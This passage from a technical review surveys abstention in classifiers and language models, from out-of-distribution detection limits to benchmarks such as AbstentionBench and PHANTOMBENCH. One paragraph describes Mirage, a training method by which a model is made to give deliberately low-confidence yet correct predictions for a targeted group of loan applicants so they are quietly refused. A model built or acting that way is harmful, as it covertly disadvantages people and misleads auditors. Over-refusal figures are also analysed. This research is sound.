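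The brighter part comes from a distinction between two kinds of learning. In uniform learning, the developer can work out in advance how many examples will be enough. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector, but nobody can say beforehand how much data it will need. Several problems that are impossible in the uniform sense become possible in the non-uniform one:

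| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known width separates them | Possible | Possible if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and the density of one kind varies smoothly, within known limits | Possible | Possible if the familiar region also has a known maximum size |
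| They never coincide, and the familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and familiar inputs have a density, so they cannot pile up on the region's edge | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

Under the gap assumption, the simplest detector accepts any input within the known distance of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it refuses fewer familiar ones as training examples are added. However, if familiar inputs fill a cube of side 1 in ten dimensions and the gap is 0.1, covering the cube takes at least 3.9 billion examples. An image has thousands of dimensions, although a well-trained network may compress it into a description in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs lie further apart.

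A gap is also implausible for many of the conditions that matter in practice. Fog thickens gradually, so between a clear runway and an invisible one, some unfamiliar images differ very little from familiar ones. A gap is more plausible when the new inputs are a different kind of thing, such as X-rays sent to a classifier of street signs.

These worst-case impossibility theorems show that for every detector, some pair of distributions defeats it, but floodwater or a new scanner may not produce such a pair. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* suggests that practical detectors may do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data happen to have convenient properties. That is plausible, but data from the old conditions cannot show whether a particular new condition shares those properties.

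### What it takes to earn claim B

A developer can justify claim B, or something close to it, in two ways. One is to collect inputs from the new conditions. The inputs don't need labels if the right answers have not changed and the developer's class of rules contains a good rule. But once somebody has collected dashcam footage of blizzards, even unlabeled, blizzards are no longer wholly untested.

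The other way is to assume something about conditions that nobody has sampled, for instance that no kind of input will become more than three times as common, or that anything new will lie at least a certain distance from everything old. Engineers can argue about a stated assumption and sometimes test it, but they can do neither if a vendor offers only a confidence threshold and its error rate on held-out data. Either way, the developer also needs a figure for coverage in the new conditions, because err_Q alone does not give the error on accepted inputs.

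## Experiments on classifiers that reject uncertain inputs

A developer who cannot justify an assumption about new conditions can still look at how gates behaved when researchers deliberately changed the conditions. The researchers usually keep a trained classifier and a confidence score fixed. They then alter the test data gradually, for instance by blurring photographs more and more, or collect test data somewhere new, such as another hospital. Because they know the correct answers, they can plot accuracy on accepted inputs against coverage for every possible threshold.

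Such a plot makes a gate look more useful than it would be in practice, because the researchers find the threshold that gives, say, 80% accuracy by checking the answers. A developer has to set the threshold in advance, usually on familiar data, without knowing what accuracy or coverage it will give in the new conditions.

### How far a real gate falls short of an ideal one

Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 images right. An ideal gate would accept those 800 before any of the others, so accuracy would stay at 100% up to a coverage of 80%. Beyond that, only wrong answers are left to add. Accuracy falls to 89% at a coverage of 90%, and to 80% when the system answers everything. If a is the classifier's accuracy on all inputs and c is the coverage, the best possible accuracy on accepted inputs is

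$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the selective classification gap as the difference between the accuracy a gate achieves on accepted inputs and the accuracy an ideal gate could achieve with the same classifier and coverage. A gap of 0.05 means that the gate's accuracy is 5 percentage points below the ideal. Averaging the gap over all levels of coverage gives a single number for the gate.

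They trace the gap to five causes:

- some inputs have no certain right answer;
- the classifier is too simple for the task;
- the confidence score puts inputs in the wrong order;
- the test set is too small to measure accuracy precisely;
- training was imperfect, or the data have shifted.

Their bound on the effect of a shift depends on how much the old and new data differ, so a developer with no data from the new conditions cannot calculate it.

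Rabanser and Papernot ran one test of shift on CIFAR-10C, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's doctoral thesis, reports that the gate fell short of ideal performance by an average of 0.4 percentage points on clean images and 10.6 points at the highest severity. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs and that the classifier becomes confidently wrong.

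Part of that increase occurs because a classifier that makes more mistakes gives the gate more mistakes to rank wrongly. A gate that refused inputs at random would have an average gap of −a ln a, where a is the classifier's accuracy. If the network got 95% of the clean images right, which is typical for its type, the random gate's gap would be 0.049, and the real gate's gap was about 8% of that. The random gate's gap cannot exceed 0.368 at any accuracy, so at the highest severity the real gate's gap was at least 28% of the random gate's. The larger number of errors therefore cannot explain the whole increase, and the gate also got worse at ordering inputs.

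The gate was still useful. If the network's accuracy at the highest severity was 60%, random refusal would have had a gap of 0.31, and the real gate removed about two thirds of that. "No longer isolates" is therefore too strong. The figures fit a gate that still tends to accept easier inputs but accepts many more confident mistakes than before.

Researchers can increase artificial damage in steps, but it may not resemble what happens in use. Rabanser and Papernot also tested a cancer detector on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the test images come from a different hospital system. The average gap was 0.081 on familiar data and widened at the new site. This is better evidence about hospitals than tests on blurred photographs, but it covers only one change of site, and another hospital's stains and scanners might have had a larger or smaller effect.

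### Why better calibration does not close the gap

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the rate of correct answers, so that the classifier is right on 80% of the inputs with a score of 0.8. Developers often correct an overconfident network by fitting an adjustment on held-out data. Suppose the adjustment turns every 0.9 into 0.75 and every 0.8 into 0.6. The scores are now more accurate as probabilities, but the order of the inputs from highest to lowest score is the same. If the system accepts the 70% of inputs with the highest scores, it accepts the same inputs as before and makes the same mistakes.

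The most common adjustment, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With three or more classes, this can occasionally change which of two inputs has the higher confidence score. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, dividing the raw outputs by 3 changes one input's score from 0.576 to 0.411 and another's from 0.512 to 0.428. Such swaps require an unusual combination of outputs and rarely make much difference.

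The thesis compares four scores on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, with no shift in the data. Each table cell shows the average gap, followed by the calibration error in brackets, and lower is better for both.

| Confidence score | Small network | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.086 (0.142) | 0.033 (0.052) | 0.031 (0.066) |
| Same, with temperature scaling | 0.085 (0.008) | 0.033 (0.045) | 0.032 (0.050) |
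| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 (0.116) | 0.028 (0.034) | 0.028 (0.046) |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 (0.019) | 0.026 (0.026) | 0.026 (0.030) |

Temperature scaling cut the small network's calibration error from 0.142 to 0.008 but barely changed its gap. Self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful examples during training, reduced the gap a little. The ensemble, which averages five separately trained networks, did best. It may give different scores to two images that one network scores equally, because the five networks' predictions agree on one image and differ on the other. Some of the ensemble's advantage may also come from making fewer mistakes.

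Good calibration on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that the gate will work after a shift. It does not show that the gate ranks inputs well even on that data, and the calibration was fitted to conditions the developer expects to change.

### Training a gate on the classifier's mistakes

Rabanser and Papernot also suggest a way to test whether a confidence score could rank inputs better. A developer trains a second, small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. If the second network predicts them better than the classifier's confidence does, those features contain useful information that the confidence score leaves out. On CIFAR-100, the second network predicted mistakes clearly better than the highest probability did, with or without temperature scaling, but barely better than the ensemble did.

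In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tried an earlier version of a separately trained gate on a language model that answers questions by picking out words from a passage. They trained the model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other question sets, such as trivia or questions about news stories. The model's accuracy was 81% on SQuAD and between 18% and 48% on the others.

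The model was less confident on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to reflect its lower accuracy. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. If equal numbers of both kinds received that score, the model would be right on 62.5% of them, and the score would look almost perfectly calibrated. But a gate with a threshold just below 0.6 would accept the answers to both kinds of question at that score.

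Kamath and colleagues then trained a gate, which they call a calibrator, to predict whether the model's answer was right. Its inputs were the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. For training they used 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one unfamiliar set, and they tested the gate on a different unfamiliar set. Averaged over all 20 pairings, these were the shares of questions that each system could answer at a given accuracy:

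| Gate | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Ideal gate for the same model | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Training a gate accounted for most of the 7.8-point improvement at 80% accuracy, and adding unfamiliar questions contributed 2.4 points. The gain from the added questions is modest, but because they were unlike the test data, it is more relevant to untested conditions than a gain from matching data would be.

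The size of the gain depends on what the two unfamiliar sets have in common. Training the calibrator on trivia questions with passages from web searches helped most with other questions of that type. No other set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require the reader to combine several facts. Passage length was one of the calibrator's most useful inputs, and without it coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%. Since passage lengths differ greatly between the sets, the calibrator may partly have learned to recognise which set a question came from, which would not help with unfamiliar questions about passages of ordinary length. When the test contained only unfamiliar questions, the calibrator did hardly better than using the model's highest probability.

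A more recent method needs no unfamiliar data. *Know When to Abstain* starts from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let p_c(x) be how often an input like x occurs among those the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) how often it occurs among those it gets wrong. The lemma implies that the best score is the ratio

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

Of all gates that refuse a given share of the correct answers, one that uses this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. The two densities are unknown, so the method estimates them from labelled training images. In one version, the score is higher when an image's internal features are close to those of images the classifier got right, and lower when they are close to those of images it got wrong. The best results came from adding a second score, the margin between the classifier's two highest raw outputs.

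The test used ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and six altered or re-collected versions of it, including sketches and damaged images. One classifier's error on accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage and all seven sets, was 8.4% with the highest probability as the score, 5.7% with the margin alone, and 5.0% with the margin and the distance score combined. Most of the gain came from the margin, an existing score that takes one subtraction to compute. On Amazon product reviews with a shift, the best combination lowered the error only from 13.9% to 13.6%.

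These results seem to contradict the CIFAR-10C experiment. *Know When to Abstain* also reports the gap on a scale where 0 is an ideal gate and 1 is random refusal. With the highest probability as the confidence score, the gap was 0.54 on ordinary ImageNet but 0.33 on the test with damaged images, so the gate appeared to work better under the shift. This is probably because the second test mixed damaged images with ordinary ones. Damage makes a classifier both less accurate and less confident, so a gate can score well by refusing damaged images and accepting ordinary ones, even if it is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones among the damaged images. Rabanser and Papernot tested each severity of damage separately, which removes that advantage.

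Mixtures of ordinary and unusual inputs are realistic for a search engine that receives a few odd queries among many ordinary ones, but less so for a fogged-up camera, where every image is damaged until somebody cleans the lens.

### Uncertain, distant and unfamiliar inputs

None of these scores measures whether an input is unfamiliar, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* is a basic flaw in using a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to assign, and a distance score measures whether the input's internal features lie far from those of the training data. The classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input whose features are close to those of the training data.

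A classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several things, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, so more than one label fits. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images from outside ImageNet's categories, confidence scores were higher for a random familiar image than for a random unfamiliar one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

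Classifiers can also give confident answers to unfamiliar inputs. Their uncertainty did not distinguish pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the categories, from ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks and several sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

Distance scores fail for a related reason. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so it represented the two animals in much the same way. A standard distance score ranked cats and dogs correctly 54% of the time.

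Even if the useful features are present, a developer may not know which ones to measure. The researchers improved the distance score by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the features that best separated the familiar images from a particular unfamiliar set. But the features that helped detect one unfamiliar set made others harder to detect, so choosing the right features required knowing in advance which unfamiliar images would appear.

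Common remedies helped less than one might hope:

- *An extra "none of these" category.* A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It then put bottles and cans in that category correctly, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.
- *Training the network to be unsure about a varied set of outside images.* This improved detection of most new categories. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the old categories, which the network should have gone on recognising.
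- *Larger networks and more data.* Even for the largest network tested, a detector trained on examples of both kinds would still have ranked more than one pair in 20 wrongly on a hard set. No gate that uses the same features can be expected to do better.
- *Measuring disagreement among plausible networks.* The more familiar data the networks see, the more they agree, including on unfamiliar inputs. In a small experiment, detection became worse as the training set grew.

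Ensembles rely on this kind of disagreement, and they were the best at deciding which inputs to reject in the CIFAR-100 comparison. The two results are compatible because Rabanser and Papernot asked whether ensembles could pick out mistakes on familiar images, while Li and colleagues asked whether disagreement reveals images of a new kind.

That difference is also the main reply to Li and colleagues, because a gate does not have to detect unfamiliar inputs if it can detect the ones the classifier will get wrong. Kamath and colleagues rejected the idea of refusing every unfamiliar question because their model answered 40% to 48% of such questions correctly on four of the five sets. The ratio in *Know When to Abstain* is also defined without reference to whether an input is familiar.

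The reply resolves about half of the problem. A classifier that can give only one label is more likely to be marked wrong on a photograph of several objects, so a gate that refuses such photographs may be working as intended. But Li and colleagues say that users will often prefer a system that handles noisy images or a new hospital's scans to one that only flags them.

But the reply does not apply to the striped textures or the dogs. When an input belongs to none of the classifier's categories, every answer is wrong, and a gate that accepts the input has missed an error by any definition. Estimating p_c and p_w from familiar data does not solve this, because the new mistake may not resemble any recorded one. Claim C, that the gate will refuse what the predictor cannot handle, is therefore most plausible when the categories stay the same and the new conditions cause kinds of mistakes the developer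 has already seen.

### Whether the refusal rate predicts accuracy

When a classifier is used in new conditions, its operator usually has no correct answers to check its outputs against, but can always count its refusals. If the refusal rate reliably indicated accuracy, the operator could use it to tell when the classifier was performing poorly.

Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method based on this idea, called average thresholded confidence. It works as follows:

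1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled examples from the old conditions.
2. Choose a threshold such that the share of those examples with a confidence score below it equals the error rate.
3. Collect unlabelled examples from the new conditions, and count the share with a score below the same threshold.
4. Use that share as the estimate of the error rate in the new conditions.

For example, suppose a network that sorts recycling classifies 900 of 1,000 labelled photographs correctly at its old plant, and its confidence is below 0.7 for 100 of them. At a new plant, its confidence is below 0.7 for 250 of 1,000 unlabelled photographs, so its estimated accuracy there is 75%.

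The method does not assume that the photographs below the threshold are the ones the network gets wrong. At the old plant, perhaps 60 of the 100 low-scoring photographs were wrong and 40 were right, while another 40 of the high-scoring photographs were wrong. The estimate is correct because the two groups of 40 cancel out. If a gate refuses everything below the threshold, then in any conditions

$$\text{error rate} - \text{refusal rate} = \Pr[\text{accepted and wrong}] - \Pr[\text{refused and right}]$$

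where the error rate is the one the classifier would have with no gate. Step 2 makes the right-hand side zero in the old conditions, and the estimate is good if it stays near zero in the new ones. Suppose that at the new plant 150 of the 250 low-scoring photographs are wrong and 100 of the 750 high-scoring ones are wrong. The error rate is then 25%, as estimated. If a new kind of packaging makes the network confidently wrong on 300 of the high-scoring photographs instead, the error rate is 45%. The refusal rate is 25% in both cases.

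Garg and colleagues found that their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, on tests that included damaged images, re-collected test sets and new varieties of old categories. On such shifts, confidence tends to fall along with accuracy, so the refusal rate is informative about accuracy. They also showed that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without some assumption about the shift. As with the lung scans in the previous section, two labelling rules can fit the same data, and the classifier then has the same refusal rate under both rules but different accuracy.

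Other experiments, though not designed to test this estimator, show how the balance can fail. On the runway images with frosted blur described earlier, the gate refused 19% of images, only about half the detector's failure rate. With altered brightness, the detector failed about as often as with blur, but the gate refused more than twice as many images.

In a language experiment by Li and colleagues, an operator would have seen little change in the refusal rate when the model was given unfamiliar data. The model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the threshold was set to refuse 5% of familiar sentence pairs. The model refused less than 5% of pairs from SNLI, another collection with the same three labels, so it could still have been right about many of them. It also refused less than 8% of pairs from QNLI, where the three labels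 don't apply because the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

The striped textures are a more extreme case. The classifiers were as uncertain about them as about ordinary photographs, so the estimator would have predicted ordinary accuracy, even though no answer could be right. Garg and colleagues' results do not cover this case, because they tested shifts that kept the old categories. But an operator with only unlabelled images may not know that the categories have changed.

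A model's refusal rate can also be high where its predictions are accurate. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes a method called Mirage, which a dishonest lender could use to train a model to give low-confidence but correct predictions for a chosen group of applicants. During training, a penalty pushes the model's probabilities for that group towards an even split, with a slight tilt towards the right answer. The model then refuses those applicants because its confidence is low, and the lender can send them through a slow manual review without openly rejecting anyone. An auditor can detect this if a labelled reference set includes enough of the affected applicants, because the model's predictions for them will be correct far more often than its confidence implies.

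## Experiments on language models that say they do not know

An image classifier's gate uses a number that the classifier computes along with its answer. A language model can also refuse in words, by writing "I don't know" instead of an answer. The same network then produces both answers and refusals, so training that changes one can change the other.

"I don't know" can mean that nobody could answer the question, or only that the model can't. Nobody can say how many eggs are left in a basket without knowing how many there were at the start, but a hard geometry problem has an answer that a small model may be unable to find. Most experiments on abstention use questions that nobody could answer. Claim C, that the gate will refuse what the predictor cannot handle, covers both kinds.

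### How developers make a model abstain

Prompting takes the least work. The operator adds a standing instruction to abstain when a question has no reliable answer, or shows the model a few worked examples. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on questions paired with suitable replies, including "I don't know".

The third method is reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For maths problems, a right answer usually scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores 0.05 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is always better than abstaining. If abstaining scores c instead, a model maximises its average score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds c. This is Chow's rule with a refusal penalty of 1 −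 c.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that this scheme often breaks down in practice. A model that gets few problems right early in training earns more by abstaining on nearly all of them, and soon has no right answers left to learn from. In a maze with a distant goal and an easily reached safe square, every fixed reward of 0.3 or more for the safe square produced an agent that always went there. A reward of 0.1 produced one that almost never did. Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each problem:

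$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

Here p_S is the chance that the model gives a right answer and p_E the chance that it gives a wrong one. The first term falls without limit as p_S approaches zero, which stops the model from giving up altogether. Suppose c is 0.8 and the model is right in 60% of its attempts at some problem. Under the simple reward, it should never attempt the problem. Under this formula, it does best by attempting it half the time, so it keeps practising.

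*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses a different reward. On an answerable question, the model receives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, it receives 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also correctly explains what is missing. A model that recognises a question as answerable but cannot solve it therefore does better to guess. This reward trains a model to recognise unanswerable questions, whereas GracefulRL, which uses only answerable problems, trains it to recognise problems it cannot solve.

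### How researchers score abstention

*Abstention recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A model that abstains on every question has perfect recall, so recall means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. Some studies instead report precision (the share of abstentions that were correct) or F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1.

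F1 penalizes over-refusal less than it may seem to. If 45% of the questions in a test are unanswerable, a model that refuses every question has a recall of 100%, a precision of 45% and an F1 of 0.62.

### The same models, near-perfect and near zero

The broadest test so far comes from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled 20, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions in total, along with answerable ones. They sorted the questions into six overlapping kinds:

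| Kind | An example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which numbers will win next month's lottery? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | Who won the latest election? (held after the model's training) |
| Subjective | Is the seaside a better holiday than the mountains? |
| Underspecified context | What dose should this patient have? (no weight given) |
| Underspecified intent | What is the population of Springfield? (there are many) |

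Some of the maths and science questions were ordinary problems with everything before the final question deleted. A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right on 88% of a sample checked by people.

Across the models tested, recall was nearly perfect on BIG-Bench Known Unknowns, which has only 46 questions, and nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. MediQ is closer to a use in which a wrong answer could hurt someone. No model consistently outperformed the others. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, but not in general.

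A developer who had tested a model only on questions with no known answer could therefore have reported excellent abstention, even though the model almost never abstained on incomplete medical cases. Differences in difficulty do not easily explain this result. If some datasets were merely harder, the models would probably rank in roughly the same order on each one. Figures from Liang and colleagues allow us to check this. The table gives recall in per cent on three tests, with over-refusal in brackets where they measured it.

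| Model | Abstain-Test | Abstain-QA | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.4 (18.8) | 30.0 (15.3) | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.8 (8.5) | 10.3 (1.0) | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 (12.7) | 35.5 (8.8) | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2 (8.5) | 9.1 (0.2) | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.9 (11.5) | 34.7 (8.5) | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4 (10.9) | 31.2 (4.3) | 72.1 |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 68.1 (20.4) | 40.1 (16.8) | 91.4 |

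Excluding Abstain-R1, which had special training, the model with the lowest recall on Abstain-Test has the highest recall on SelfAware. The rank correlation between recall on the two tests is −0.09, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but picking the model with the highest recall on one test would not have given the best model on the other.

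### What size and reasoning training do

Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and found almost no difference in average recall, although larger models usually do better on benchmarks. More accurate models abstained more on maths problems with missing information, but less on questions whose answers had changed since their training.

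Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. To isolate the effect of this training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, even on maths and science, the subjects of the reasoning training. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), it got more answerable problems right, but its abstention stayed level or got worse.

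The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. An instruction describing when to abstain raised recall in both reasoning and ordinary models, with little loss of precision.

The main commercial models in *AbstentionBench* (GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) all came out in 2024, and their successors may abstain more often. The effect of reasoning may also depend on the model. Varying o1's reasoning effort in *AbstentionBench* gave mixed results. In a newer test on invented terms, described below, the open model GPT-OSS 20B made up a meaning for 55% of the terms at its low reasoning setting and 41% at its medium one. That comparison leaves out replies in which the model ran out of space before answering, which was common at the medium setting.

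### Two attempts to train abstention that carries over

If models do poorly on many kinds of unanswerable question, a developer can train them to do better. The training helps in untested conditions only to the extent that the improvement carries over to questions unlike those used in training.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 4,600 examples drawn mostly from AbstentionBench's datasets, then trained it with reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Recall rose from 9.4% to 68.1% on Abstain-Test, which comes largely from the same datasets as the fine-tuning examples. It rose less on the two tests that played no part in the training, by 10.1 points on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test, and by 9.1 points on SelfAware.

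The gain on unseen tests was about a sixth of the gain on the familiar one. This ratio understates the improvement on SelfAware, where the original model already abstained on 82.3% of questions and the training halved its misses. But SelfAware's score counts only recall, so a model that had merely become more reluctant to answer would also improve. Abstain-QA is more informative because Liang and colleagues measured over-refusal there, and it rose by only 1.5 points. The gap between the model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions widened from 14.7 to 23.3 points, so some ability to tell them apart carried over. Qwen2.5 7B had a larger gap on the same test, 26.7 points, with no special training.

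Over-refusal rose by a similarly small amount on Abstain-Test, from 18.8% to 20.4%, but this comparison doesn't show the full loss in performance on answerable questions. Trained without unanswerable questions, the model got 67.5% of answerable questions right and refused 0.5% of them. Adding unanswerable questions to the training lowered its accuracy on answerable ones to 57.2%. The size of the penalty for needless refusals also matters. Without the penalty, recall reached 82.4%, but the model refused 36.2% of answerable questions.

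Much of the improvement may have come from telling the model what the researchers wanted. With five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, the original 3B model's recall on Abstain-Test rose from 9.4% to 59.2%, while over-refusal rose to 23.2%. Because the model improved this much without further training, it probably already had some ability to recognise unanswerable questions.

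Arora and colleagues ran a harder test of transfer, because their training contained no unanswerable questions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 maths problems, each with a sentence telling the model how cautious to be, from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to being careful and avoiding guessing (c = 0.8). The model learned from its own results which problems to decline.

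On AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, moving from the lowest to the highest level of caution cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Assuming the model attempted every problem at the lowest level, its coverage fell from 100% to about 27%. Its error on accepted inputs fell from 79% to about 33%, which is a large improvement but still means that about one in three of the cautious model's answers was wrong.

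They then tested the model on a sample of 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, on subjects such as history, medicine and ethics. Average F1 rose from 0.472 with a fairly optimistic instruction (c = 0.2) to 0.677 with the most cautious one. A standard Qwen model of the same size scored 0.590, although it was scored by a different method. The researchers describe this as a hint of generalisation.

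The rise in F1 from 0.472 to 0.677 is weaker evidence than it appears, because without a separate over-refusal rate, nobody can tell how much of it reflects better judgement and how much reflects more refusal. Of the sampled questions, 44.7% were unanswerable, so a model that refused every question would have had an F1 of about 0.62 on the pooled sample, more than the standard model and not far below the cautious one. This comparison is rough, because the published figure is an average over datasets with different shares of unanswerable questions. The effect also varied between datasets. However, AbstentionBench's scoring puts the method at a disadvantage, because it counts a refusal as wrong whenever the question has an answer, even if the model could not have found it, and this model had learned to decline such questions.

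### Training that stays narrow or wears off

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine more directly where abstention training spreads. They used a statistical method to estimate which examples in a fine-tuning set most affected a model's tendency to abstain on questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise. They then replaced the replies in 1,600 of these examples, 2.5% of the set, with abstentions and trained four small models on the modified set.

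Recall rose most on the two targeted kinds of question, and much less on subjective questions and those with missing context. On questions with missing context, the targeted method often did worse than rewriting 1,600 randomly chosen examples, which had a weaker but broader effect. A developer who chooses training examples to fix known failures may therefore get less improvement on undiscovered ones.

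The rewriting also led OLMo2-7B, the largest of the four models, to refuse more answerable questions. The version with the highest recall abstained on 63% of unanswerable questions, up from 47%, but its precision fell from 77% to 68%. Luo and colleagues describe the over-refusal as minor, but their published figures imply that it rose from roughly 11% to roughly 24% of answerable questions, nearly as many percentage points as recall gained. The model's choices about whether to answer were right 70% of the time both before and after, so most of the change looks like a greater tendency to refuse.

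Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Feng and others in 2024, which found that models fine-tuned to abstain struggle to do so in new domains.

Later training can also undo abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example replies, followed by training on people's preferences, improved abstention on most kinds of question but reduced it on those with missing context. A final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered abstention overall. Arora and colleagues saw a sharper loss within a single training run. They used an alternative method that kept adjusting the reward for abstaining to match the model's success rate. The model learned to abstain on about 30% of problems, but after about 850 training steps, abstention suddenly fell below 0.5%.

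Developers regularly train deployed models further, so a test of when last month's version abstains is weak evidence about this month's, even if the questions users ask have not changed.

### Invented things and rare ones

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests language models on made-up names, which they cannot have learned about. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of text with over two trillion tokens. A model that gives information about one of the remaining names has almost certainly invented that information.

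Whether a model abstained depended heavily on the wording of the question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain on 2.8% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but on 35% of the same terms when asked what they meant, a question that presupposes they exist. A change in wording can thus create an untested condition even when the subject is the same.

Training models in a specialist field did not reliably help them abstain. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma model, failed to abstain on 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the ordinary version. But BioMistral, another medical model, failed on 76%, compared with 67% for the general model it came from, and a legal model also did worse than its general counterpart.

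Few users ask about things that do not exist, so tests with invented names are more useful if they predict how models respond to obscure real names, such as the name of a rare disease. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four types of question and two sets of names. Abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.755 with those for real names that appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, but at only 0.322 with those for common names. Replies about invented and rare names were also similar in form, for example in how often the models expressed uncertainty or suggested that the user had made a spelling mistake.

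The correlation is useful evidence that a model which rarely abstains on invented names will rarely abstain on rare ones. It does not show that the model abstains on the right ones, because abstaining on a rare disease is correct only if the model would otherwise have answered wrongly, and the comparison counts abstentions without checking this. The correlation also describes averages over whole sets of names, so it gives little guidance about any particular disease.

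Some of the most cautious models scored well partly because they abstained more often in general, including on common names. Even correct abstentions can mislead, and Jung and Gonen found false information about related things in 11 of the 64 abstaining replies they read. A web search often helps with invented names because it finds nothing, but Jung and Gonen point out that a search for a rare real name may return a few results, and the model can then still give a wrong answer.

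### What happens inside the model

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, investigated why models answer when they should abstain. Before a language model writes its first word, it has a score for every word it could begin with. The researchers took the highest score among first words that lead to an answer and subtracted the highest score among those that lead to an abstention. A positive margin predicts an answer. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched the model's behavior 97.6% of the time.

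A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information about which questions were unanswerable. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

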